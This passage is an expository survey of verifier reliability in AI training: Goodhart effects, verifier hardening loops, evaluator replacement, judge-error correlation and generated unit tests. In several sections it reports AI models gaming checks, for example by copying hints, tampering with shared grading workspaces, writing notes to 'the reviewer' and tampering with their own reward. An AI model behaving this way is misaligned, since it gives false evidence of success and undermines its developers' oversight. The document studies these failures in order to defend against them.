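If a score's errors are independent of quality, selecting for high scores can be useless in the limit, but it can't do worse than choosing a candidate at random. It can do worse only if large errors tend to occur in low-quality candidates. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call the useless case the weak Goodhart's law and the harmful case the strong Goodhart's law, and prove that the tail of the discrepancy between score and goal determines which occurs.

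### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

The calculations above treat error as random noise that was there before anybody started optimising. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, list this as only one of four ways in which optimising a proxy can break its link to the goal. MIRI's *New paper* (2018), a short summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrates them with a coach who uses height as a proxy for basketball ability:

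- *Regressional*: choosing by the proxy also selects for noise. Height does help, but a random seven-footer is probably worse than the best player, who is 6'3".
- *Extremal*: at extreme values the usual relationship no longer holds. The tallest person on record, at 8'11", needed leg braces to walk.
- *Causal*: the proxy and the goal go together, but changing one doesn't change the other. Somebody who practises basketball in order to grow taller will be disappointed.
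- *Adversarial*: other people learn what the proxy is and exploit it. Aspiring players lie about their height.

The regressional kind is the easiest to handle. *Embedded Agency* (2019) recommends using Bayes' rule, which in the normal case above means halving every score. Halving doesn't change which candidate scores highest, but a developer who knows that some scores are noisier than others can shrink the noisier ones more and choose better.

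Extremal effects are harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply outside the tested range. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds faster than it was designed for. Data from calm days would not show this error. Optimists can respond by restricting a search to the range where someone has compared the score with reality, but this rules out the most unusual designs, which may be the ones they were hoping to find.

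A causal effect can arise when a learned verifier rewards a feature that accompanies quality but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* suggests answer length as an example. Informative answers may tend to be both long and good, so a reward model could learn to favour length. Optimising against it would then produce longer answers that are no better. Running a program avoids this problem because the result depends on what the program does, not how it looks.

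The adversarial kind needs a person or system that acts on the proxy with a different goal. The 2022 paper on reward models describes this as unlikely in its experiments, because its models were too weak to manipulate a score deliberately, and warns that the trends it measured might break down for stronger models. Manheim and Garrabrant connect this kind to a possibly apocryphal story from colonial India, where the authorities paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them, which nobody had done before the reward existed. Training a model on a score raises the same worry, since the reward may create behaviour that wasn't in the original sample.

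### Why training can be worse than sampling

As the access-control experiment showed, training can teach a model to produce the wrong answers that a verifier accepts. This raises $f$ even though the verifier is unchanged, and precision can fall below what sampling would have given.

Moya and colleagues worked out when this happens. Let $A$ be the share of the model's answers that the verifier accepts and $q$ the share of those that are wrong, so that the share of right answers is $A(1-q)$. Suppose training raises $A$ from 50% to 60% while $q$ rises from 20% to 40%. The reward has gone up, but the share of right answers has fallen from 40% to 36%. In general, correctness falls while reward rises when

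$$A\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot A$$

where the dots mean rates of change. The left side is the correctness lost as accepted answers shift towards errors, and the right side is the correctness gained from higher acceptance.

Whether $q$ grows in the first place depends on what the model learns from its rewards. Let $g$, $h$ and $r$ be the average directions in which a small change to the model's weights makes right answers, accepted wrong answers and rejected answers more likely. The accepted wrong share grows exactly when

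$$(h-g)\cdot(g-r) + q\,\lVert h-g\rVert^2 > 0$$

The second term is never negative and grows with $q$. The first term can be positive or negative. In a coding exercise, learning to read the specification carefully should favour right programs over wrong ones that pass, which makes the first term negative and helps limit errors. Learning to match the examples in the prompt also separates right programs from rejected ones, but it may favour programs that only match the examples.

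In a small simulated learning problem with known right answers, Moya and colleagues found that the effect of training depended on the starting value of $q$. At 10%, correctness improved along with the reward. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. These thresholds are specific to that simulation, but the pattern is discouraging for training on very hard problems, where $q$ starts higher. Under the precision formula, if a verifier accepts one wrong answer in twenty, $q$ starts at only 5% when the model is right half the time, but at 83% when the model is right one time in a hundred.

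The same researchers trained Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model, to replace the digits in a sequence according to a rule. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and every prompt included a hint with those two right and the earlier ones wrong. After 20 rounds, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers on test prompts, but only 2.2% of them were correct. In the precision formula, $f$ had reached about 99%. The experiment made cheating unusually easy, since the hint was always there and the model had already seen examples of copying it, so the result shows that the failure can be severe but doesn't measure how often it happens.

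Drift penalties don't reliably solve this problem. Moya and colleagues proved that no method using only the training record can guarantee fewer accepted errors while preserving right answers, because the record doesn't show which accepted answers are wrong. Their results assume a verifier that never changes and never rejects a right answer, and a perfectly smooth version of training, although the language-model experiment used ordinary training. Optimists have good reason to reject the assumption of a fixed verifier, since developers can change it and can pay for outside information about correctness. When the researchers corrected training using the true verdicts on a random quarter of accepted answers, the small model reached 95.2% correctness on the same task. That correction needs someone who can tell right answers from wrong ones, which is easy for digit sequences but may be very hard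 for the work that optimists hope to make checkable.

### Is checking easier than doing?

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth questions the premise behind the whole programme, that checking a solution is easier than finding one. In his view, people often draw this belief from thinking about P versus NP, which doesn't support it in general because NP is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. As a counterexample, he points out that it is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will stop.

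Several commenters objected that this compares two different jobs, because the writer needs only one program of their choice, while the checker has to handle every program anyone might submit. One suggested that the writer should have to supply a proof with the program, and that the checker should reject any pair whose proof is too hard to follow. Lean works much like this. A defender who accepts the halting example can still say that it applies only to checkers who have to take whatever they are given.

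Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, made a similar reply. He thinks most people's intuition comes from everyday experience, such as finding it easier to review a paper than to write one. Borderline cases are hard to check, but a customer who can't tell whether a pile of sand is tall enough can ask for a taller one. Similarly, a user can reject any program that doesn't obviously stop. This amounts to using the strict verifier described earlier, with many false negatives and very few false positives.

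Wentworth answered that this becomes much less promising when someone is trying to fool the checker. Reviewing papers seems easy, he said, because reviewers don't have to catch every error, and hardly anybody would feel competent to review if missing one meant a death sentence. Christiano replied that in that case "no one would be competent to write papers either", and that delegating work to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching problems. He accepts that a flaw in software is hard to find, because a defender has to look everywhere for something an attacker can hide in one place. But he argues that another AI can search for the flaw, and that a person can usually confirm it quite easily once the AI points to it. The alignment researcher Jan Leike relies on the same idea in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*.

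They also disagreed about the evidence. Christiano had looked at entries from a contest for writing innocent-looking malicious code and found the tricks easy to recognise once somebody explained them. He asked for examples of flaws that remain hard to confirm even after being pointed out. Wentworth thought that people would mostly fail to notice such cases even if they were common. He cited unreliable juries as indirect evidence that a lawyer can expose a bad argument without convincing the jurors. Christiano replied that researchers can look for flaws that take one hour to confirm, then ten, then a hundred, and can settle disputes about software by carrying out the attack. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth later described this disagreement as his best guess at the main difference between their views of AI, because easy checking would make delegation workable in general.

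Christiano seems to be right about software, where a failing input or a working attack proves that a flaw exists. His case is weaker for something like a business strategy, where people may just argue about whether a supposed flaw is real. Another commenter objected that fixing one reported flaw after another doesn't show that none remain, which is a problem even for software.

Requiring only that a check have a meaningful chance of catching problems also suits delegation better than search. A fraudster with a 50% chance of being caught may decide not to try, because being caught has serious consequences. In best-of-n, a rejected attempt wastes only the computation that produced it. If a check catches nine in ten bad answers, a model that writes a million bad answers will get about 100,000 past it.

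## The view that checks work if they are repaired and audited

Many of the pessimists' results assume that the verifier stays fixed while a model searches or trains against it, but in practice developers change their verifiers all the time. On the third view, no check is ever finished, but developers can keep a check reliable against the model it scores if they attack it themselves, repair the defects they find and compare its verdicts with better evidence.

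Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company repaired and audited its checks. In February 2026 it noticed that a model in training was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks with no mention of a reviewer. The model was also adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the training environments, which consist of tasks and the checks that score them. In April it froze all changes to its environments for about a month. Staff flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems ranging from exploitable rewards to broken tasks, and reinstated those only after fixing them.

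Before the freeze, Anthropic had been producing environments faster than it could vet them. Under the rebuilt process, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms, and the monitors missed some flawed environments. Repair is possible at this scale, but it takes a lot of human attention, and several research groups have tried to automate more of the work.

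### Attacking a check in order to repair it

Exploitable checks are common. One automated audit cited in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) flagged over a quarter of the tasks in 168 benchmarks. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), Zeng, Zhong and colleagues asked three leading models to pass the checks on 1,860 command-line tasks without doing the work. The models succeeded on 409 tasks (22%).

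Many of these exploits work because the agent and the verifier share a workspace, so the agent can tamper with files or tools that the verifier relies on. The researchers start by moving the grading to a separate workspace. A program runs a known good solution in a throwaway copy of the original workspace and records which files the solution changes. When an agent finishes the task, the program copies only the agent's versions of those files into the separate workspace, where the verifier scores them.

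Two copies of a fairly small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, then attack and repair the verifier for up to 15 rounds:

1. The attacker reads the verifier's code and gets three attempts to earn full marks without doing the task.
2. If an attempt earns full marks, another model judges whether it was a cheat or an honest solution.
3. The fixer proposes a repair to the verifier, the workspace or the list of files to copy.
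4. The repair must pass three tests. A review confirms that it doesn't weaken the check or change the task, known honest solutions still pass, and a fresh model can still solve the task without seeing the verifier or a solution.
5. If the repair passes, the next round attacks the repaired version. Otherwise the fixer tries again, using the reasons for the rejection.

The researchers tested the results with stronger models that had taken no part in the repairs. These are the shares of attempts by Claude Opus 5 that passed, on 102 tasks:

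| Attempts | Original check | Separate workspace | After the repair loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |
| Cheating, without help | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Cheating, with a list of known exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Cheating, with the verifier's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

Separating the workspaces stopped most of the known exploits but did little against an attacker who could read the code. The loop helped more against that attacker, whose success rate fell from 96% to 77% in the first two rounds but only from 67% to 63% in the last five. Repeated rounds of attack and repair still worked better than a single repair. When the fixer made one repair after seeing up to 15 successful attacks, 83% of attempts by attackers who could read the code still succeeded.

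The three tests on each repair stop the fixer from simply making the verifier reject more of everything. Without these tests, the loop reduced cheating with the code slightly further, to 57.5%, but only 71.2% of honest attempts passed. In the precision formula, this means the fixer lowered $f$ partly by lowering $s$.

On tasks that involved speeding up graphics-chip programs, the loop had to verify both correctness and speed. One task needed five repairs. Some of the later exploits gave correct answers during the correctness check but skipped the work during the timing, so the fixer had to make the verifier use fresh data for every timed run and check the result.

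The model calls used to harden each task cost about $1.45 for command-line tasks and $4.42 for graphics-chip tasks, excluding some judging and review. At those rates, hardening 10,000 tasks would cost between $15,000 and $45,000, which is little money for a large laboratory. But Zeng and colleagues have not yet trained a model against the repaired checks. Their figures come from three attempts per task, while training may reward thousands of attempts.

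A repair loop can also mislead its developers if they measure success with the same tool that guides the repairs. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) re-measures its results on simulated websites with a separately written analyser and replays some tasks by hand. The share of tasks wrongly counted as feasible was 2.3%, down from 12.4% before repair. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, similarly advises scoring a trained model again with a panel of verifiers that were not used in its training.

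### Replacing the evaluator as the agents improve

When the task is to write a paper or an informal proof, the verifier is usually another model, and its mistakes are harder to fix one at a time. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) improve the evaluator alongside the agents it scores. "Red Queen" refers to the idea in biology that each species must keep adapting because its competitors do. Their system keeps a growing collection of agents, each a language model wrapped in code, and repeatedly edits that code to make new versions.

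The difficulty is that a changing evaluator makes scores impossible to compare. The system handles this by dividing the search into periods called epochs:

1. Within an epoch, one frozen evaluator grades every agent.
2. The search meanwhile produces challengers to that evaluator and tests them on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with labels from people or objective tests.
3. At the end of the epoch, a challenger takes over only if it does better on the anchor.
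4. After a replacement, the system deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator, and re-grades old agents only when the search returns to them.
5. In some runs, the outputs that the old evaluator accepted then become test cases, and later challengers earn credit for rejecting them.

The anchor limits how far the evaluator can drift. Let $Q$ be an evaluator's true score on the anchor, and suppose each measured score is within $\eta$ of the true one. Then, if the anchor alone decides the replacement,

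$$Q(\text{new}) \ge Q(\text{old}) - 2\eta$$

If the measurements are accurate to two percentage points, for example, a replacement can be at most four points worse than its predecessor. This limit applies only to answers like those in the anchor, and an agent may learn to produce different ones.

The best evidence comes from programming, where hidden tests determined the results. During this search, an evolving code reviewer supplied an additional score. The best resulting agent passed 82.1% of the held-out tasks on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, compared with 75.0% for a search with a fixed evaluator.

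The results for scientific papers are much harder to interpret. The average acceptance rate across four AI reviewers rose from 21.8% to 40.5%, but one reviewer accepted 5% of the same writer's papers and another accepted 86%. No human reviewed any of them. The fifth step did correct an obvious bias, since a reviewer from the fixed search had accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human ones, and the new reviewer accepted both at similar rates. But the system rewarded reviewers for rejecting papers that an earlier reviewer had accepted, and no one had established that those papers were bad.

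The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that an evaluator and an agent that adapt to each other can settle into a new, better-hidden form of reward hacking. It also concludes that evaluators still need preference data from people. The Red Queen system gets its outside information from the anchor, so someone has to keep the anchor relevant as the agents' work changes.

### Using experts to confirm specific errors

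Where only an expert can recognise a right answer, the aim is to waste as little expert time as possible. If experts read everything a verifier accepts, the number of candidates they read for each right one is the inverse of precision:

$$1 + \frac{(1-p)f}{ps}$$

With $p = 0.01$, $s = 1$ and $f = 0.05$, this comes to about six. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) try to minimize $f$ while keeping $s$ above a set level, such as 95%, because losing a rare correct solution could mean losing a discovery.

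Running the same judge more times gave a better estimate of how often it would reject a solution, but the share of wrong solutions it could filter out soon levelled off. The researchers therefore split the job between two models. The first searches for errors in the whole solution, then in smaller and smaller parts of it, and describes each suspected error. The second considers one suspected error at a time and decides whether it is real and whether it ruins the solution. It does this 16 times per error, and the system rejects the solution if enough of those verdicts confirm any one error.

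This is close to Christiano's argument that a flaw is easier to confirm than to find, and the experiments support it. On research-level mathematics problems, the same model was much better at judging a specific error than at judging a whole solution. Across three benchmarks, the method left experts with 46% fewer wrong solutions to read than voting did, and 57% fewer after the researchers trained the second model for its task. They chose the rejection thresholds using the same benchmarks, so thresholds chosen in advance would probably do somewhat worse.

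Experts can still have a lot of solutions left to check. On the research-level problems, when each method wrongly rejected 5% of right solutions, the untrained version rejected 58% of wrong ones and voting rejected 36%. If one solution in a hundred were right, an expert would have to read about 45 candidates to find each right one with the untrained version, compared with about 68 with voting.

Nie and colleagues also used stronger models to examine 11 OpenAI preprints, and in each they found mistakes that human experts confirmed. The main conclusions still held after revision. This is good evidence that the method can direct experts to errors other checks have missed, although a paper in which it finds nothing may still be wrong.

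### Separate scores for acceptance, quality and cost

A repaired check can still give misleading results if it combines several questions in one number. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, propose three separate measurements. A gate decides whether a result is acceptable at all, an objective measures how good it is, and a meter records what it cost to produce. Their example is a bracket that must carry a load and should be as light as possible. If $G$ is 1 for a bracket that carries the load and 0 for one that doesn't, and $m$ is its mass, the score is

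$$G \cdot \min\left(3,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{\log(m/m_{\text{base}})}{\log(m_{\text{ref}}/m_{\text{base}})}\right)\right)$$

Suppose an ordinary bracket weighs 2 kg ($m_{\text{base}}$) and the best known one weighs 1 kg ($m_{\text{ref}}$). A 2 kg bracket then scores 0, a 1 kg bracket scores 1 and a 500 g bracket scores 2, because each halving of the mass adds one point. The score stops rising at 3, which prevents one unusual task from dominating an average and limits how much a simulator error can inflate the score.

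Pass/fail scoring hides any improvement beyond the passing mark. On a benchmark of programming contests, nearly half of the AI runs beat the median human contestant, but the top ten models tied when runs were scored only on whether they reached that level. Dong and colleagues also re-ran 13 command-line tasks whose tests measure a quantity such as speed but record only whether it meets a threshold. Three models tied on pass/fail. On one task, all three passed every time, but one model's typical program ran 10.9 times as fast as the starting version, while the other two models' typical programs ran 1.3 times as fast.

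Keeping the measurement can help with audits too. Two runs in that experiment had passed by cheating, and both stood out in the raw figures.

Cost needs its own column because it can outweigh the other two. Six agents tied at the top of one leaderboard, but their typical use of tokens (the units of text a model processes) differed more than sevenfold. When the researchers included cost in a single score for the programming contests, the resulting ranking of recent models correlated negatively (−0.35) with the contests' own ratings.

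The scheme suits engineering, but many tasks have no natural quantity to measure. Only 18 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a popular command-line benchmark, are graded by comparing a quantity with a threshold. The researchers acknowledge that professional documents graded against a rubric have neither a clear pass-or-fail check nor a single objective.

### Two checks in series

Another way to strengthen a weak check is to add a second one and accept only answers that pass both. In the earlier example, with $p = 0.01$, $s = 1$ and $f = 0.05$ for each check, this raises precision from about 17% to about 80% if the two checks' errors are independent. Out of 100,000 answers, the first check accepts all 1,000 right ones and 4,950 wrong ones, and the second accepts only about 248 of those 4,950. If both checks accept the same wrong answers, all 4,950 get through and precision stays at about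 17%.

Real pairs of checks usually fall somewhere in between. If their false positives have correlation $\rho$, the share of wrong answers that pass both is

$$f^2 + \rho f(1-f)$$

Two recent papers measured how strongly the errors of language-model judges correlate. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked judges which of two replies was better. The average correlation was 0.21 among ten judges made from five small open models. It was 0.56 among three leading models from different companies, which were more accurate but shared more of their remaining errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found an average of 0.39 among nine models from seven families that judged whether one sentence follows from another. Putting these values into the formula gives a rough idea of what a second judge is worth:

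| Errors of the two checks | Correlation | Wrong answers that pass both | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 0.25% | 80% |
| One leading model, one small open model | 0.07 | 0.6% | 63% |
| Small open models | 0.21 | 1.2% | 45% |
| Nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.1% | 32% |
| Leading models from different companies | 0.56 | 2.9% | 26% |
| Identical | 1 | 5% | 17% |

These are only illustrations, because the measured correlations cover all the judges' errors, not just false positives. They also come from ordinary answers. Training a model against both checks would reward wrong answers that pass both, so the checks' errors could overlap more.

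Larger panels don't solve the problem. By a standard formula, $n$ judges with average error correlation $\rho$ carry as much information as $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$ independent ones. Hossain and colleagues' ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, and Kohli's nine to about 2.2. All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when less than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The best single judge did about as well as the whole panel or better, and cleverer ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

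Using a different kind of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested three language models on 84 items that a specialised decision model had confidently got wrong. The language models repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected by chance.

Hossain and colleagues had more success mixing strong and weak models. Adding five small judges to six leading ones made the panel equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. But its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies, so a more independent panel can be less accurate. A better second check probably relies on different evidence. For example, running a program can expose a mistake that every model missed when reading it.

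### Objections and replies

Repairs cover only the defects that somebody finds. Claude Opus 5 could initially cheat on 295 tasks without help. After Zeng and colleagues' repairs, it could still cheat on 94 of them. It failed to cheat on the other 201, but had only three attempts at each. A defender can reply that repairs are worthwhile even if they leave a check imperfect. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) cites an experiment in which making half of the training verifiers too permissive cut a model's true capability by 7 points.

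An experiment by Anthropic suggests that flawed environments can do more harm than wasting training. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments with known flaws. In simulations, the resulting model attacked other computer systems and tampered with its own reward. The model had misbehaved less before this training. This is a strong reason to remove flaws, though it doesn't show that anyone can remove enough of them.

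A stronger model may also find exploits that a weaker attacker missed. In a later assessment, Anthropic wrote that reducing reward hacking in training becomes harder as models advance. A laboratory training its best model has no stronger one to test the checks with, so it cannot follow the usual advice to use better attackers as they become available. It can, however, let its attacker read the verifier's code. Zeng and colleagues tested repairs made with and without this access. Claude Opus 5, given the code, later succeeded in 63% of attempts when the attacker used for the repairs had been able to read it, and 91% when that attacker had not. Access to the code can therefore make up for some difference in ability, but nobody knows how much.

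Finally, audits return to the human judgement that the check was meant to replace. Even correcting for a judge's known error rates takes human labels. If a judge accepts a share $a$ of all answers, the share that are really right is

$$p = \frac{a - f}{s - f}$$

For example, if a judge with $s = 0.95$ and $f = 0.25$ accepts 60% of answers, the estimate is that only half of all the answers are right. But someone has to label answers to estimate $s$ and $f$. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, compared this correction with having people check a random sample. On a set of text questions, using a judge reduced the number of human labels needed in only 6 of 56 model-judge pairings, even assuming that the judge's verdicts were free and unlimited. On questions with images, using a judge never reduced the number of labels needed.

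The best reply comes from the same paper, where direct checking with 200 human labels estimated a model's accuracy on about 8,000 questions with a typical error of 2.5 percentage points. The number of labels needed for a given precision barely depends on how many answers there are, so auditing a million answers takes only slightly more labels than auditing 8,000. This works only for tasks where people can tell right answers from wrong ones, and it is much better at measuring average accuracy than at finding rare exploits. If one answer in 1,000 exploits a flaw, a random sample of 200 has only an 18% chance of including such an answer. Training could make that exploit common before the next audit, so auditors need to repeat their checks during training and look especially closely at answers with unusually high scores.

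## Can generated tests tell right code from wrong?

Software is the easiest place to try generated checks. A language model can write hundreds of tests in minutes, but some will expect the wrong output, and many of the others will be too easy to expose a bug.

### Soundness and discrimination

This short Python function decides whether a year is a leap year:

```python
def is_leap(y):
    return y % 4 == 0 and (y % 100 != 0 or y % 400 == 0)
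```

Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except that a century year must also be divisible by 400. A careless programmer might remember only the first part and return `y % 4 == 0`. Here is how the two versions do on three tests, the last of which has the wrong expected output:

| Test | Right version | Careless version |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 is a leap year | passes | passes |
| 1900 is not a leap year | passes | fails |
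| 1900 is a leap year | fails | passes |

A test suite is sound if right code passes it, and it discriminates if wrong code fails it. Unsound tests cause false negatives, and tests that don't discriminate allow false positives. The 2024 test and the first 1900 test are both sound, but only the latter exposes this bug. The last test is unsound, and the careless version passes it because whoever wrote the test made the same mistake.

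Improving soundness can easily damage discrimination, and vice versa. A test writer can keep tests sound by using only easy years like 2024, or reject every wrong program by writing tests that no program passes. Unusual inputs like 1900 are the most likely to expose a bug, but they are also the ones for which a model is most likely to get the expected output wrong.

### Where tests come from

Test inputs are fairly easy to generate. A model can write them one at a time, or write a small program that produces thousands within the limits of the task. In *CoSPlay* (2026), a model lists plausible ways of solving the problem and how each might fail, then writes tests that target those failures.

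Expected outputs are harder to generate than inputs. The most reliable source is a reference solution, a program people already trust, such as the old payroll program in the earlier example. Without one, the developer can run many candidate programs and take the output that most of them produce, or have a model work out the output from the task description. *ACE* (2026) uses a model to generate only inputs, then runs candidate programs on them to see how they behave. A crash on a valid input is a bug whatever the right output is, but detecting a wrong output requires something to compare it with.

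### Planting bugs to test the tests

Developers can measure soundness by running correct programs on the tests. Discrimination is harder to measure, because nobody knows in advance which bugs a program will have. A common substitute is line coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests execute, but it can be very misleading. For example, the single test for 2024 executes the only line of the leap-year function's body, so coverage is 100% even though the careless version passes.

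Mutation testing measures discrimination more directly. A tool makes many copies of a right program, plants one small bug in each, and runs the tests on every copy. The kill rate is the share of these copies that fail:

$$\text{kill rate} = \frac{\text{planted bugs caught}}{\text{planted bugs}} \times 100$$

For the leap-year function, a tool might make five faulty copies by changing `and` to `or`, changing `or` to `and`, and reversing each of the three comparisons. The test for 2024 catches three of them, and adding the sound test for 1900 catches the other two, so the kill rate is 100%. This shows only that the tests catch the kinds of bug the tool planted. A function that treats no century year as a leap year also passes both tests, even though it is wrong about 2000.

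Mutation testing is still much more informative than coverage. *RM-RF* (Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that generates tests to catch planted bugs. Engineers accepted more than 70% of its tests, and many of the accepted tests caught more planted bugs without covering any new lines. But the system takes a lot of computation because it has to run the tests again for every planted bug. Bruches and colleagues trained a model to predict from the text alone whether a new test would run, add coverage or catch more planted bugs. Its average F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, was 0.69. That may be good enough for a first screening, but not to replace running the tests.

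### Weak tests in a hardware benchmark

*GateTruth* (Bhadra, 2026) applied mutation testing to benchmarks where a model writes the description of a digital circuit. Each circuit is then simulated and checked by a testbench, the hardware equivalent of a test suite. Bhadra could audit 46 of the 50 designs in RTLLM v2.0, a widely used benchmark of this kind. The median testbench caught 74% of the planted bugs, and 33 of the 46 fell below Bhadra's standard of 95%. Three caught none, including one for an 8-bit adder where the only planted bug inverted the sum.

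Larger designs had weaker testbenches. The median kill rate was 100% for the third of the designs with the fewest planted bugs and 61% for the third with the most. This is a concern for anyone using the benchmark's scores to judge whether models can design complicated circuits. One reference design also failed its own testbench because it gave wrong answers to simple divisions such as 123 divided by 123.

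Some planted bugs don't change what a program does, so no test could catch them, and a kill rate below 100% doesn't always mean that the tests are weak. But it is hard to tell which bugs are harmless. In Bhadra's own suite of 60 tasks, the tool had left out some bugs that Bhadra judged undetectable. When Bhadra ran 72 of these bugs, the testbenches caught 36. Bhadra first reported that all 60 testbenches met the 95% standard. Correcting the exclusions reduced the number to 49, and a stricter definition of a caught bug reduced it to 46.

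The kill rate is a proxy for the quality of a test suite, so it is also open to the same Goodhart effect as the tests themselves when it becomes a target. Bhadra had revised ten testbenches specifically to reach a 95% kill rate, but seven still fell short after the corrections because part of the apparent improvement had come from leaving bugs out.

### Training a model to write better tests

Ordinary language models are poor at writing tests for hard problems, but reinforcement learning makes them much better at it. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced CURE, a method in which one model learns to write both programs and tests. For each problem, the model writes 16 programs and 16 tests, and CURE runs every program on every test. The results form a pass matrix, a grid like the leap-year table above. When the model later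 chooses among its own programs, it picks the one that passes the most tests.

In the leap-year table, both versions pass two tests out of three, because the unsound test cancels out the good one. Wang and colleagues therefore train for "reward precision", the probability that a right program passes more tests than a wrong one. Let $p_u$ be the chance that a generated test is sound, $p_{01}$ the chance that a wrong program passes a sound test, and $p_{00}$ the chance that it passes an unsound one. The result depends on

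$$\mu = p_u(1-p_{01}) - (1-p_u)\,p_{00}$$

The first term is how often the right program passes a test that the wrong one fails, and the second is how often the reverse happens. If $\mu$ is positive and the tests are independent, reward precision approaches 100% as the number of tests grows. Suppose 80% of tests are sound, and a wrong program passes 40% of the sound tests and 10% of the unsound ones. Then $\mu$ is 0.46, and extra tests help. If instead only 40% of tests are sound and a wrong program passes half of the unsound ones, which is quite possible when every answer is yes or no, $\mu$ is −0.06 and extra tests make the choice worse.

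CURE rewards each test according to an estimate of $\mu$. If every right program passes the test, the test earns a point for each wrong program that fails it. If any right program fails, the test loses a point for each wrong program that passes. When training rewarded soundness alone, wrong programs passed 42.2% of sound tests, compared with 36.5% under the full reward, so the model had drifted towards easier tests. CURE needs no reference solution, but it needs trusted tests during training to decide which programs are right.

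Soundness improved the most. On problems from the Codeforces programming contests, the share of sound tests written by a model with 14 billion parameters rose from 21% to 82%. The model solved 12% of the problems on its first attempt, up from 7%. When it used its own tests to pick the best of 16 programs, it solved 26%, up from 12.5%. Working out the right output for one input is evidently much easier than writing a program that handles every input, which supports the optimists' view that checking can be easier than solving.

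In *ATGEN*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2025) focus on the tester, a model that receives a buggy program and must write a sound test that exposes the bug. Once it succeeds, the system collects more attempts at the same problem from GPT-4o-mini and looks for a wrong one that passes the new test. That program becomes the next target, so the bugs get harder to find as the tester improves. The system checks each expected output against a reference solution and uses human-written tests to confirm that the new program is wrong.

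Before training, 14.4% of the 7-billion-parameter model's tests were sound and exposed the bug. Reinforcement learning on a fixed set of bugs raised this to 34.0%, and adding the ever-harder bugs raised it to 37.0%. Most of the gain therefore came from reinforcement learning on the fixed set.

Li and colleagues also measured the conflict between the two demands. When they rewarded the model separately for inputs that could expose the bug and for correct expected outputs, 63% of its inputs could expose the bug, but only 45% of its outputs were correct. When they rewarded only tests that met both demands, the figures were 48% and 68%. About 30% of tests met both demands under either reward, so changing the reward affected which demand the tests tended to fail without making more of them useful.

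Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, train a model to write correct tests first, then correct tests that also catch wrong programs. In the first stage, a test earns a reward if its expected output matches the reference solution's. When about 75% of tests match, the second stage begins, and a test earns a reward only if it also catches a wrong program that the model wrote recently. Starting with the second stage hardly worked, because the untrained model almost never earned a reward. Training only on the first stage gave modest gains, since correct tests can be trivial.

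They also prove a guarantee. Let $\alpha$ be the share of tests that are unsound and $\delta$ the share that catch a given wrong program while being sound, taking the wrong program that is hardest to catch. If there are $N$ candidate programs, at least one of them right, and $K$ independent tests, and $\delta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the chance of choosing a wrong program is at most

$$(N-1)\,e^{-K(\delta-\alpha)^2/2}$$

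With 16 candidates and $\delta - \alpha = 0.25$, it takes about 183 tests to guarantee an error rate below 5%. The experiments used 16 or 32 tests, so the case for the method rests on its measured gains and not on the guarantee. The main results of the three methods are as follows:

| Method | Models trained | Benchmarks | Gain on first attempt | Gain when choosing with generated tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
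| CURE (Wang and colleagues) | Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, Qwen3-4B | LiveBench, MBPP, LiveCodeBench, CodeContests, Codeforces | 5.3 points on average (7B and 14B) | 9.0 points on average (7B and 14B) |
| ATGen (Li and colleagues) | Qwen2.5 3B and 7B | APPS, Codeforces | Not applicable (trains only the tester) | 4.3 points over an earlier trained tester (APPS) |
| Two-stage (Xu and colleagues) | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B and 7B | TACO, LiveCodeBench | 9.7 points on TACO, 8.5 on LiveCodeBench (7B) | 16.7 points on TACO, 5.8 on LiveCodeBench (7B) |

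The rows aren't directly comparable because the starting models and baselines differ. All the models are small by current standards, and most of the problems are short exercises with one right output per input.

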